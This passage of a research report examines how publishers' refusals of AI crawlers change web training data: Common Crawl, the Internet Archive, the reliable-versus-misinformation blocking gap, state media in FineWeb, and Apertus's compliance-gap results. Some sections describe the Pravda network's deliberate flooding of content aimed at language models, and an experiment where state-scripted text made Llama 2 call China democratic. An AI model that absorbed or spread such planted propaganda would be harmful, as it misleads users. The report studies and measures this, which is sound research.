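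CNN, NBC and *USA Today* were among 20 publishers that opted out with the letter, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). By June, a single registry entry from the Alliance covered more than 900 news websites. That month, Tobitt reported that Digital Content Next had sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and delete what it had already collected. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

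Common Crawl hasn't announced a new removal policy since. In its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), it promises to keep refining the registry and mentions its part in the IETF's work on preference signals. Its blog covers releases, tools and conferences through October 2026, but has no post that year about removing old pages.

The Alliance's demand for a ban on AI uses is the most ambitious, because it could leave the archive open to historians while closing it to AI developers. It would be hard to enforce because anyone can download the files without an account, and Common Crawl could check little about a company that keeps its training set private. The ban would most affect developers who publish their data, such as Hugging Face, since outsiders could see if they broke it.

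The two sides also disagree about Common Crawl's funding. The Alliance calculates from tax filings that over 60% of the funds donated in 2024 came from donors tied to generative AI companies or data brokers, with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Schmidt Foundation giving more than half of that amount. Common Crawl says such donations cover a small fraction of its needs and that no donor controls what it collects or removes. For over fifteen years it relied almost entirely on the family foundation of its founder, Gil Elbaz. Both accounts can be true only if donations paid for a small part of the 2024 budget.

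### What outsiders can check

Common Crawl is open to researchers as well as AI companies, so researchers can see which pages the companies took. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti traced the rise in blocking since January 2023 through the dated robots.txt files in Common Crawl's releases. Liu and colleagues used the same source for their two-year history of popular sites. Longpre and colleagues could estimate how much training text the sites' refusals affected only because C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma are public. The 20% estimate was possible because FineWeb-Edu records web addresses and dates.

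A newspaper can search Common Crawl's index, find the capture of its story and read exactly what CCBot stored. OpenAI publishes nothing similar for GPTBot. If the newspaper later asks Common Crawl to remove the story, it loses this easy way to show a court that the archive contained it.

On average, a Common Crawl release includes valid robots.txt files for only about 409,000 of the million most visited sites. They record what a site sent to CCBot, and the site may send other crawlers something different, as Reddit's treatment of Google suggests.

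### If the open archive shrinks first

Common Crawl's October 2026 release had 2.16 billion pages, 17% fewer than the 2.61 billion reported in *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025). The foundation gives no reason for the drop. Its own choices about how much to fetch may explain more of it than blocking does, because most of the drop came by December 2025, and monthly totals have since stayed between 1.97 and 2.3 billion even as more sites disallowed AI crawlers.

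The remaining text doesn't look worse so far on the one measure available. The share of FineWeb that scores as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, even though many good sources had begun to refuse CCBot. But the score is based on how each passage reads, so it doesn't reflect which sources are missing. A hospital's well-written page about its services could score higher than a newspaper's account of why the hospital was closing.

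If the archive does shrink, academic and non-commercial projects will have the fewest substitutes, a problem Longpre and colleagues warned of in 2024. Many of these projects, such as a test of language-identification software that covers 109 languages, have little to do with chatbots. Outsiders would also lose a way to study what the larger companies are doing. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026), Lisa Macpherson of the advocacy group Public Knowledge and Anna Tumadóttir of Creative Commons worry more broadly that powerful technology firms are locking up data through exclusive deals and that rights holders' defences are making less information available.

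Publishers answer that they didn't volunteer to subsidise research, and that an archive that really served scholars wouldn't have to supply companies that compete with publishers. The objection is reasonable, but blocking CCBot affects scholars as well as those companies.

### News sites and the Internet Archive

Publishers have also begun to see other archives as a way for AI companies to get around their blocks. The Internet Archive, a separate non-profit, runs the Wayback Machine, which shows web pages as they looked on past dates. In April 2024 few sites disallowed its crawlers. Among C4's largest sources, the sites that fully disallowed them held 3.2% of tokens, about a quarter of the share held by sites that fully disallowed Common Crawl's. By January 2026 the journalism research centre Nieman Lab had found 241 news sites that disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Archive.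 By May the total was 382, 342 of them local, according to Nieman Lab's *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026).

These figures show growth but not the share of news sites that refuse, because Nieman Lab started from an existing database and added sites it found itself. Some of the 141 added sites may have had their rules in place before January. About 93% of the sites are American, and most of the local ones belong to five large newspaper groups, as heise online's *Fighting AI training* notes. So a few head offices probably made most of the decisions.

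Some of the rules affect more than the Internet Archive. Nieman Lab's list of crawler names includes Heritrix, the open-source archiving program that the Archive wrote and that national libraries also use. A site that disallows "heritrix" disallows any library crawler that keeps the program's default name. The list also includes Archive-It, a service that universities and libraries use to build their own collections.

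Publishers fear that AI companies will use the Wayback Machine to get articles they can't take from the newspapers directly, Fortune (2026) reports. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, replied, "We are collateral damage", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. Graham argues that the danger comes from bulk downloads, which the Archive already limits, and not from saving the pages.

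If Graham is right, publishers could restrict downloads without blocking the crawler. *The Guardian* has come closest to this. It still lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Archive's data interface and filters them from the Wayback Machine's pages, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). The Archive still has the copies, but ordinary readers have trouble reaching them. *The New York Times* went further and blocks the crawler by technical means, not just through robots.txt, according to the digital rights group EFF. A publisher that chooses *The Guardian*'s approach has to trust the Archive to enforce these limits for as long as it holds the copies.

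A developer that misses the hospital story can often learn about the closure from another source, but an archive can't go back and save the page as it stood that morning. EFF points out that newspapers edit and remove articles, sometimes without saying so, and that the Internet Archive often holds the only surviving copy of the earlier version. Losing these copies would also affect research on blocking. Gaps in the Wayback Machine's record already made some of Longpre and colleagues' trend lines uneven.

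## News sites: which ones block and what remains

Longpre and colleagues found a steep rise in restrictions on news text up to April 2024, but they did not separate news sites by quality. If careful newspapers block crawlers and careless ones don't, the remaining text is worse than before, even though no developer chose to make it worse.

### Reputable news and misinformation

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which rates news outlets for accuracy and political bias. Reputable sites had high ratings for factual reporting and were either near the political centre or labelled pro-science. Misinformation sites had low ratings for both accuracy and credibility. The team excluded sites that fell between these two groups.

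In May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites with one. More than a quarter of the working misinformation sites have no robots.txt file. As shares of all working sites, the figures are about 58% and 7%. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers from a list of 63, and misinformation sites named 0.77. About 40% of reputable sites disallowed no AI crawler, while three disallowed 54 each.

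Reputable sites began blocking AI crawlers faster than misinformation sites did. In copies of robots.txt saved by the Internet Archive, 23% of reputable sites disallowed an AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. The share was 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the same period, the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable publishers reacted by changing from partly admitting it to disallowing it completely.

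Popularity probably explains some of the difference, since popular sites are more likely to have staff who manage crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues conclude that it doesn't explain all of it. Using a public ranking of websites, they found that the two groups looked alike among roughly the 10,000 most popular sites but differed after that. Of the 14 misinformation sites they could reach in the top 10,000, four disallowed an AI crawler, about three times the rate for misinformation sites as a whole, though 14 sites are too few to say more. The team leaves the effects of organisation size and business model to later work.

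The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is much smaller for network blocks. The team requested each site's home page under two names associated with Anthropic and compared the replies with those to an ordinary request. For ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. For the older name, Anthropic-AI, 18.0% and 10.2% did. Nearly half of the reputable sites that refused both names also disallowed both in robots.txt, compared with only one of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both.

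Blocks that don't match a site's own file may come from a setting at its hosting company or content delivery network, as they did for many artists' websites. The test also can't distinguish sites that refuse ClaudeBot from sites that refuse impostors using its name. Either way, the 60.0% and 9.1% describe what sites ask for, and because a quarter of each group turns the crawler away, the difference in actual blocking is smaller than those figures imply.

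### Accuracy and politics

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined the same question for 3,668 news outlets with MBFC ratings in their survey of the million most visited sites in August and September 2025. The table shows how often these outlets disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot. Across the ratings, they disallowed ChatGPT-User, which opens pages for users, less often than GPTBot.

| Outlets, by MBFC rating | Share that disallow GPTBot |
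|---|---|
| All rated outlets | 34.2% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

The gaps in accuracy and politics probably largely overlap, because outlets that MBFC rates as neutral tend to be the ones it rates as accurate. The table can't show how much of the left-right difference would remain among outlets with the same accuracy rating.

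Both teams also rely on MBFC, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. MBFC's staff rate outlets by judgement and cover mainly English-language ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also use a measure that doesn't depend on MBFC, which scores websites by whether registered Democrats or registered Republicans shared their links on Twitter. Among the roughly 15,200 sites scored, 18.5% of those with a balanced audience disallowed GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one.

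On this measure, politically balanced sites still block AI crawlers more often than skewed ones, but left and right no longer differ. The claim that right-wing sites are especially open to AI crawlers therefore depends on whose ratings one uses. The timing suggests that AI is the reason for the gap between balanced and skewed sites. In September 2022, before GPTBot existed, 2.6% of balanced sites and 3.0% of skewed ones disallowed Common Crawl's CCBot.

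For a story like the hospital closure, the hospital company's own pages are more likely than a conspiracy site to substitute for the newspaper's report. Neither team compared newspapers with company websites directly, but across the million sites, more than 14% of news and politics sites disallowed GPTBot, compared with 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shops.

### How selective refusal changes the mix

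Suppose a crawler visits 500 reliable and 500 unreliable news sites of equal size, and every refusal keeps it out. At the refusal rates for sites with high and low factual reporting, 277 reliable sites refuse and 223 remain, while 18 or 19 unreliable sites refuse and about 481 remain. Reliable sites fall from 50% of the collection to about 32%.

In general, if reliable sites start with a share *s* and refuse at rate *a*, while unreliable sites refuse at rate *b*, the reliable share of what remains is:

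```
s(1 − a) / [ s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − b) ]
```

If *a* equals *b*, the share stays at *s*, so a network block that affects both groups equally shrinks the collection without skewing it. The formula also shows how much the result depends on the starting share.

| Assumptions | Reliable share before | Reliable share after |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot rates (55.4% and 3.7%) | 50% | 32% |
| CCBot rates in the Steinacker-Olsztyn sample (48.3% and 3.1%) | 50% | 35% |
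| GPTBot rates, with mostly reliable sites to begin with | 90% | 81% |
| GPTBot rates, new crawl added to an equally large older one without refusals | 50% | 42% |

The last row is closest to the situation of an established developer, which can keep using pages it collected before the refusals. The first row describes a newcomer that has to crawl everything itself.

These estimates treat all sites as equal in size, which probably understates the effect of blocking because large publishers refuse crawlers more often than small ones. They also assume that every refusal works, which overstates the effect, since some crawlers ignore robots.txt and copies of articles remain on other sites.

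### What happened to FineWeb

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested for a real change in FineWeb, the English dataset that Hugging Face filters from Common Crawl's releases, by comparing its first release from 2020 with one from 2025. Sources that MBFC rates high for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of the tokens in 2020 and 0.26% in 2025.

That is close to what refusals alone would produce. If 48.3% of the text from these sources had disappeared and nothing else had changed, their share would have dropped from 0.46% to about 0.24%. Refusals may therefore explain the drop, but the comparison uses only two releases, five years apart. Common Crawl's choice of pages varies between releases, and the rest of the web grew in the meantime.

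The same paper gives several figures for political content, and they are easy to misread because they can't all be shares of the same total.

| Reported change in FineWeb | Likely base |
|---|---|
| High-factual news: 0.46% to 0.26%, 2020 to 2025 | All tokens in the release |
| Hyperpartisan right: 19.3% to 24.8%; hyperpartisan left: 18.9% to 22.4%, 2020 to 2025 | Unstated, probably tokens from outlets with a political rating |
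| Hyperpartisan sites of both sides: 27.7% to 31.0%, 2020 to 2025 | Unstated, probably tokens from sites with an audience score |
| Left up 54.6%, right up 43.5%, balanced down 11.3%, before and after 2023 | Relative changes in shares of an unstated total |

Hyperpartisan outlets can't plausibly have written 38% of a general crawl of the English web in 2020, when all the high-factual news in it made up less than 0.5%. The 38% also conflicts with the 27.7% given for the same year, unless the two figures are shares of different totals. The relative changes in the last row fit neither figure, because they imply that hyperpartisan sites started with 17–21% of the total.

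The rise from 27.7% to 31.0% is the most cautious of these figures. Among the sites whose audiences researchers have scored, the hyperpartisan ones gained about three percentage points. "Hyperpartisan" is a broader label here than it sounds, and seems to cover universities and churches as well as propaganda. The word pairs that set the left-leaning text apart include "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the American medical research agency. On the right they include "Jesus" with "God".

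Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say that they are not inferring causation, and their own test of text quality found no decline in educational material. That result is consistent with the loss of good news sources, because those sources supplied so few of FineWeb's tokens that it could lose them all without changing the average.

### Public broadcasters and state media

A later paper, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger shift in a narrower kind of source, state media. It found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. State media here includes every outlet that a state owns, runs or heavily influences, from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to government-controlled channels such as Russia's RT. The labels come from State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control governments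 have over outlets, so this evidence doesn't depend on MBFC.

Among the state media pages in English FineWeb, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Some of the rise comes from how the outlets were labeled. State Media Monitor moved the American agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled in 2025, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

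Controlled pages increased relative to independent pages in two jumps. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In late 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues infer from the page counts that publishers opting out of crawling caused the later jump.

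State media, both government-controlled and independent, made up 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Controlled outlets grew only slightly, from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent broadcasters fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The 93% figure therefore mostly reflects the decline of independent broadcasters. Training data drawn from the 2025 pages would contain roughly as much government-controlled news as before, but very little public broadcasting.

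A few organisations could have caused most of the drop. Outlets in Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 18 million of the English pages, and all of them count as independent. The global ratio would change if the BBC and its counterparts in Australia and Canada each edited their robots.txt file.

### Languages other than English

A publisher's decision to block crawlers has a larger effect in languages with less text. In FineWeb-2, which runs to mid-2024, state media supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 7.8% of Belarusian and 6.8% of Khmer, mostly from controlled outlets, according to Li and colleagues. The shares are similar for Norwegian Nynorsk (7.7%) and Scottish Gaelic (6.4%), but those pages all come from independent public broadcasters. If the broadcaster behind the Gaelic pages refused crawlers, new collections of Gaelic text could lose about 6% of their pages. State media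 make up only 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese ones, because those languages have so much other text.

Counting by web address misses copies of articles on other sites, however. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected articles that the Chinese government had scripted or distributed through an official app, then looked for long matching passages in CulturaX, another dataset derived partly from Common Crawl. More than 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and the rest were copies elsewhere. The newspaper's hospital story can likewise be collected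 from copies on other sites, which the newspaper's robots.txt doesn't cover.

Refusals in other languages don't always come from news publishers. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech sites. Among the Czech sites, defaults set by platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the opt-outs, largely because of Shoptet, a platform for online shops. In a language like Czech, a crawler that respects every signal loses many shops whose owners may never have considered whether to opt out.

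Lawenda also found that the usual lists of websites, taken from Common Crawl's releases, miss some refusals because they leave out sites that block its crawler. Compared with a random sample he drew from the Slovak domain registry, the Common Crawl list missed about a third of the opt-outs. Studies that start from such lists will therefore make the web look more open than it is.

The international evidence on news sites is older. Lawenda cites a 2024 study by Fletcher in which 48% of the top news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

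### Whether the mix changes what models say

A change in training text matters to readers only if it changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues have the best evidence that it can. They took Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta originally trained on little Chinese, and trained it further on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of web text.

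All three made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, and the scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

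The team then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to political questions, one from a Chinese prompt and one from an English prompt. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government in 75.3% of cases for questions about China, and in about half for other questions. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their language, commercial models also gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press is less free.

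These results are strong evidence that training text shapes political answers, but weaker evidence about the effect of blocking. The experiment added a concentrated dose of government text, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely that resembles commercial training. The differences between languages could have other causes, such as the views of ordinary people who write in Chinese. The team argues that state influence explains the results as a whole better than any rival explanation. It did not train a model with and without the independent news that publishers now withhold, which would settle whether blocking changes answers.

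### Sites that want crawlers to come

Some publishers want AI companies to take their text. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. France's agency against foreign digital interference, VIGINUM, exposed it in February 2024. The network republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own stories, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, calculated that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. It argued that the real audience was AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

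In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in the rest, as infoDOCKET (2025) summarises. Many reports then presented the grooming as a success.

Researchers who repeated the exercise got very different numbers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little repetition and concluded that chatbots turn to Kremlin-linked sites when they find few good sources on a topic (a "data void"). Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, criticised the earlier audits for asking few questions without explaining how they chose them, and instead generated questions automatically from both propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

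Two audits from 2026 are more worrying. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos tested claims made by a Russian organisation under European Union sanctions. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates disinformation risk, tested only topics that mainstream outlets had barely covered.

| Audit | What it asked | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
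|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the network, put to 10 chatbots | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims, 4 chatbots | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation, 5 models, 3,000 answers | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics without mainstream coverage, 2 models, 128 answers each | 70–71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000 questions on the war in Ukraine, 5 models, nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% |

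The estimates differ mostly because they used different questions. Greene and Shapiro's best reflects what people usually get, because they asked far more questions and included ordinary ones, for which the rate was lower still. GDI's is a fair warning about obscure topics, but it gives little indication of how often users ask about them.

None of these audits shows that the network's articles got into training sets and changed a model. They tested finished chatbots, many of which search the web, so a false claim may come from a page the chatbot found while answering. The network's size also suggests that it has no large effect on general training. If CCBot had collected all 3.6 million of its articles for one release of 2.1 billion pages, they would have made up less than 0.2% of it, and deduplication would remove many of them. The experiment on Llama 2 suggests that some risk remains, since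 a few thousand similar articles can matter where the training data includes little other relevant text.

If the data void explanation is right, refusals by reputable publishers also matter more when a chatbot answers a question. In May 2025, 45% of the reputable sites studied by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues disallowed ChatGPT-User, nearly as many as disallowed GPTBot. If a local newspaper is the only outlet to report a hospital closure and it refuses both bots, it leaves a void that a press office or a propaganda site can fill.

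### How developers can correct the mix

Developers filter crawled text before training on it, and some remove propaganda. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in *TildeOpen LLM* how the Latvian company Tilde did this for TildeOpen, an open model for 34 European languages. Tilde removed sites on lists of banned and untrustworthy domains, including the Pravda network. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the company sorted it into 200 topics by vocabulary and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The researchers believe no earlier model had used such a filter.

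A list of domains can't catch copies on other sites, and copies made up most of the Chinese government text that Waight and colleagues found. Deleting whole topics catches the copies but also removes honest Russian-language reporting on the war, along with other writing that shares its vocabulary. Tilde published its method, so outsiders can debate that choice, but most commercial developers don't say what they remove.

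Developers can recover some of the missing news through licences. Several large newspapers that block other AI companies allow OpenAI, so the shift in FineWeb overstates the loss for a developer with contracts, but may accurately reflect it for a university that relies on open datasets.

Another remedy, suggested by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, is to measure which sites have refused and adjust the sampling to compensate. In the example of 1,000 sites, a developer could restore the balance by drawing on each remaining reliable site about 2.2 times as often as on each unreliable one. This works for the general tone and quality of the text, but it can't supply facts that only the missing sites reported. The model would train on more reliable journalism about other subjects, but its information about the hospital closure would still come from the hospital.

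## Apertus and training only on permitted pages

A developer could respect every site's refusal and train only on the remaining pages. Apertus, a family of open language models, is the largest public attempt to do so. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe the first two models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

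### How Apertus applied new refusals to old pages

Most developers who respect robots.txt respect the version that was in force when the crawler visited. The Apertus team used a later version:

1. It ranked web domains by how much text they supplied to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, then took the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
2. It downloaded the robots.txt file of every site it could still reach in January 2025.
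3. It looked for rules against a list of AI crawlers.
4. It deleted the pages those rules covered from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

If the newspaper published its hospital story in 2019 and disallowed GPTBot in 2023, the story is excluded from the Apertus training set. A rule against one common AI crawler is enough. This goes beyond what robots.txt requires, since a rule against GPTBot applies only to OpenAI. The filter removed about 8% of English tokens and 4% of tokens in other languages.

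The filter also misses some refusals. It checks only sites on the two lists, and it assumes a site permits training if its robots.txt is unavailable, so a newspaper that has closed down can't opt out. It makes the same assumption about sites that block crawlers only at the network level. Copies of excluded pages on other sites stay in the data unless those sites also opt out.

Partly to limit the harm from copies that slip through, the team also trained the models with the Goldfish objective, in which the model processes every token but gets no training signal from about one in 50. It can still learn what a passage reports, but it has trouble reciting it word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this suppressed verbatim recall even of texts the model had seen 128 times.

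### How Apertus compares with other models

The Apertus team compared its models with others, using versions without chat training. The table gives average scores in percent on two groups of tests. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is fully open, meaning its parameters, data and code are all public. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters but not the training data.

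| Model | General language understanding | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |

The small Apertus model is competitive. The large one matches Llama on language understanding, but on factual knowledge it trails Llama by 8 points and Qwen by 14.

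The missing 8% of English text is probably not the main cause of that gap. OLMo 2 32B also beats Apertus 70B on facts, with less than half the parameters and with public data. The Apertus team suspects that it set the 70B model's learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, too low. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English, which helps on some tests and not on others. Apertus 70B had the best score of the models compared on XCOPA, a test of everyday reasoning in several languages, but scored 65.2 against Qwen's 83.3 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in English.

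Comparisons between developers can't separate these causes. That takes two models that differ only in whether they saw the refused pages.

### The data compliance gap

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained pairs of models to measure the data compliance gap, which they define as the difference in performance between a model trained on a full collection and one trained on the same collection without the pages whose owners have opted out. Both models have the same architecture, size and amount of training. For a given dataset, the gap depends on the task, the model's size and how long it trains.

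Several of the researchers also built Apertus, so they had reason to hope for a small gap. But their method is public, and they report the results that didn't support that hope.

The full collection was FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb. Removing pages that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025 cut its tokens by 8%. News, science and health sites lost the most. The share of news articles fell and the share of personal blogs rose, but the mix of topics otherwise barely changed.

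The team then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. For the third model, they also removed all the pages of 1,158 news publishers, to simulate a future in which every news publisher refuses.

| Training text | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| All of FineWeb-Edu | 42.5 |
| Without pages that refuse AI crawlers | 42.8 |
| Also without the 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 |

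The model trained without the refused pages is slightly ahead, but the gap is close to zero. Its lead comes from a single test, WinoGrande, where it scored 57.5 against 52.2 for the model trained on the full collection. Without WinoGrande, the full-collection model leads by 41.4 to 41.1, which is also too little to matter.

On a separate benchmark of factual knowledge, the model trained without the refused pages did worse on facts that come from tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead it. It did no worse on political claims or on facts that change over time, even with all the news publishers removed.

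#### Adding specialised text back

Retraining a model for every field would take a lot of compute, so Fan and colleagues used an approximation for specialised knowledge that required less. They took a model trained only on permitted pages and continued training it in several versions. One version saw only more permitted text, and each of the others also saw refused pages from one field. The table shows the longer runs, which came to 1.7 trillion tokens in total.

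| Refused text added back | Test | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Questions from Reuters articles | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| News | Facts that change over time | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| Medicine | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Medicine | Public health and science claims | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| Maths and science | SciQ (school and college science) | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Fan and colleagues see a consistent gain only in medicine. The gain is small, about two points, but larger than the random variation between the other versions on the same tests. In the shorter, 100-billion-token runs, the medical text did not help on PubMedQA.

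The news and medical rows are not equal tests, because the refused news came to about 1 billion tokens from ten sites and the refused medical text to about 10 billion from nine. The team mixed each into a collection of 4.5 trillion tokens in its natural proportion, so the last 100 billion tokens would have included about 22 million tokens of refused news and 220 million of refused medical text. The news result shows that restoring a tiny amount of news late in training does little, which isn't surprising.

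### Why removing a site can cost so little

Filtering out a site by its web address does not remove the facts it reported from the training data. Fan and colleagues searched the full and filtered versions of FineWeb-Edu for long passages that also appear on the *New York Times* site. The filter reduced the share of documents containing such a passage by only a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%. They found that many of the remaining matches were articles republished on other sites, including a personal blog. For Medical Xpress, a health news site, the share fell by less than a tenth, largely because the site republishes press releases that also appear elsewhere.

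The basic facts of the hospital story would probably remain available in the same way. Three aggregators copied the story, and the town council's minutes and a Reddit thread may give the date of the closure and the number of beds. A model needs only one of these sources to learn those facts, and a fact that matters to many people usually appears in many places.

This reasoning is weaker when few other sources carry the information.

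- **Recent news.** On the morning the newspaper publishes, there may be no other account. The Reuters questions in the experiment came from articles that had had years to spread across the web, so they can't measure this loss.
- **Medicine.** A blog may report that a drug works but leave out the dose, the side effects and the size of the trial. Journals and specialist reference sites hold that detail, and many of them refuse crawlers.
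- **Small languages.** If the public broadcasters that publish in Scottish Gaelic refused, a model could still learn the facts from English pages, but it would lose examples of how people write Gaelic, and few other sites could replace them.

### What the tests can't detect

The models in the paired runs were very small, and some of their scores are hardly better than guessing. The model trained on all the data scored 20.8% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, and 52.2% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%. Scores this close to guessing have little room to fall when a model is trained on less text.

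The researchers wrote 1,000 four-choice questions about facts in *New York Times* articles. The model trained on the full collection answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without refused pages answered 27.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 89.8%. Because the first two models scored so close to the 25% that guessing would give, the 1.4-point difference between them doesn't show how much a model like GPT-4o would lose without those pages.

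Fan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models memorise more and learn faster, and they leave open whether the gap grows with size. Apertus 70B doesn't answer that question, because its report compares it with other developers' models and not with an otherwise identical model that was also trained on the refused pages.

The tests are also almost all in English, and their questions have one correct answer. They would not detect a change in viewpoint, such as when a model gives the right date for the hospital's closure but repeats the company's explanation of it. The Llama 2 experiment with Chinese government articles suggests that such changes can be large when a model has been trained on little other text about the subject.

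### Apertus 1.5 and the refusals since January 2025

The newer Apertus models came out in July 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the team continued training the first models, adding 4 trillion tokens for the 8B version and 2 trillion for the 70B. The added tokens include images and audio.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the 8B model leads fully open models of its class on tests of knowledge and culture, and that it follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight ones. They acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones overall. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, counts more than four million downloads of Apertus in its first year but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness.

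The project still promises to respect opt-outs retroactively, but it hasn't updated its record of them. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the training data runs up to April 28, 2026, but the team filtered it with the same list of robots.txt files as before, from January 2025. A newspaper that first disallowed GPTBot in June 2025 is therefore not on the list, and its new stories could still reach Apertus through Common Crawl unless it had also disallowed CCBot.

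Another difficulty is that version 1.5 continues the training of the first models, so it keeps whatever they learned from the newspaper's pages. Public AI expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years", and the team could fully honour newer refusals in that model by training it from scratch with a current list.

An up-to-date list would probably remove much more than 8% of the English text, given Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's estimate of over 20% for older FineWeb-Edu text. Their estimate isn't directly comparable because it covers only popular sites and a single crawler. The paired runs measure the effect of an earlier, milder level of refusal.

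### Using only openly licensed text

Apertus uses a web page unless its owner has objected. A stricter rule would allow a text only if its owner has given permission or nobody owns the copyright. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) followed this rule in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collecting 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, old books, encyclopedias and transcripts.

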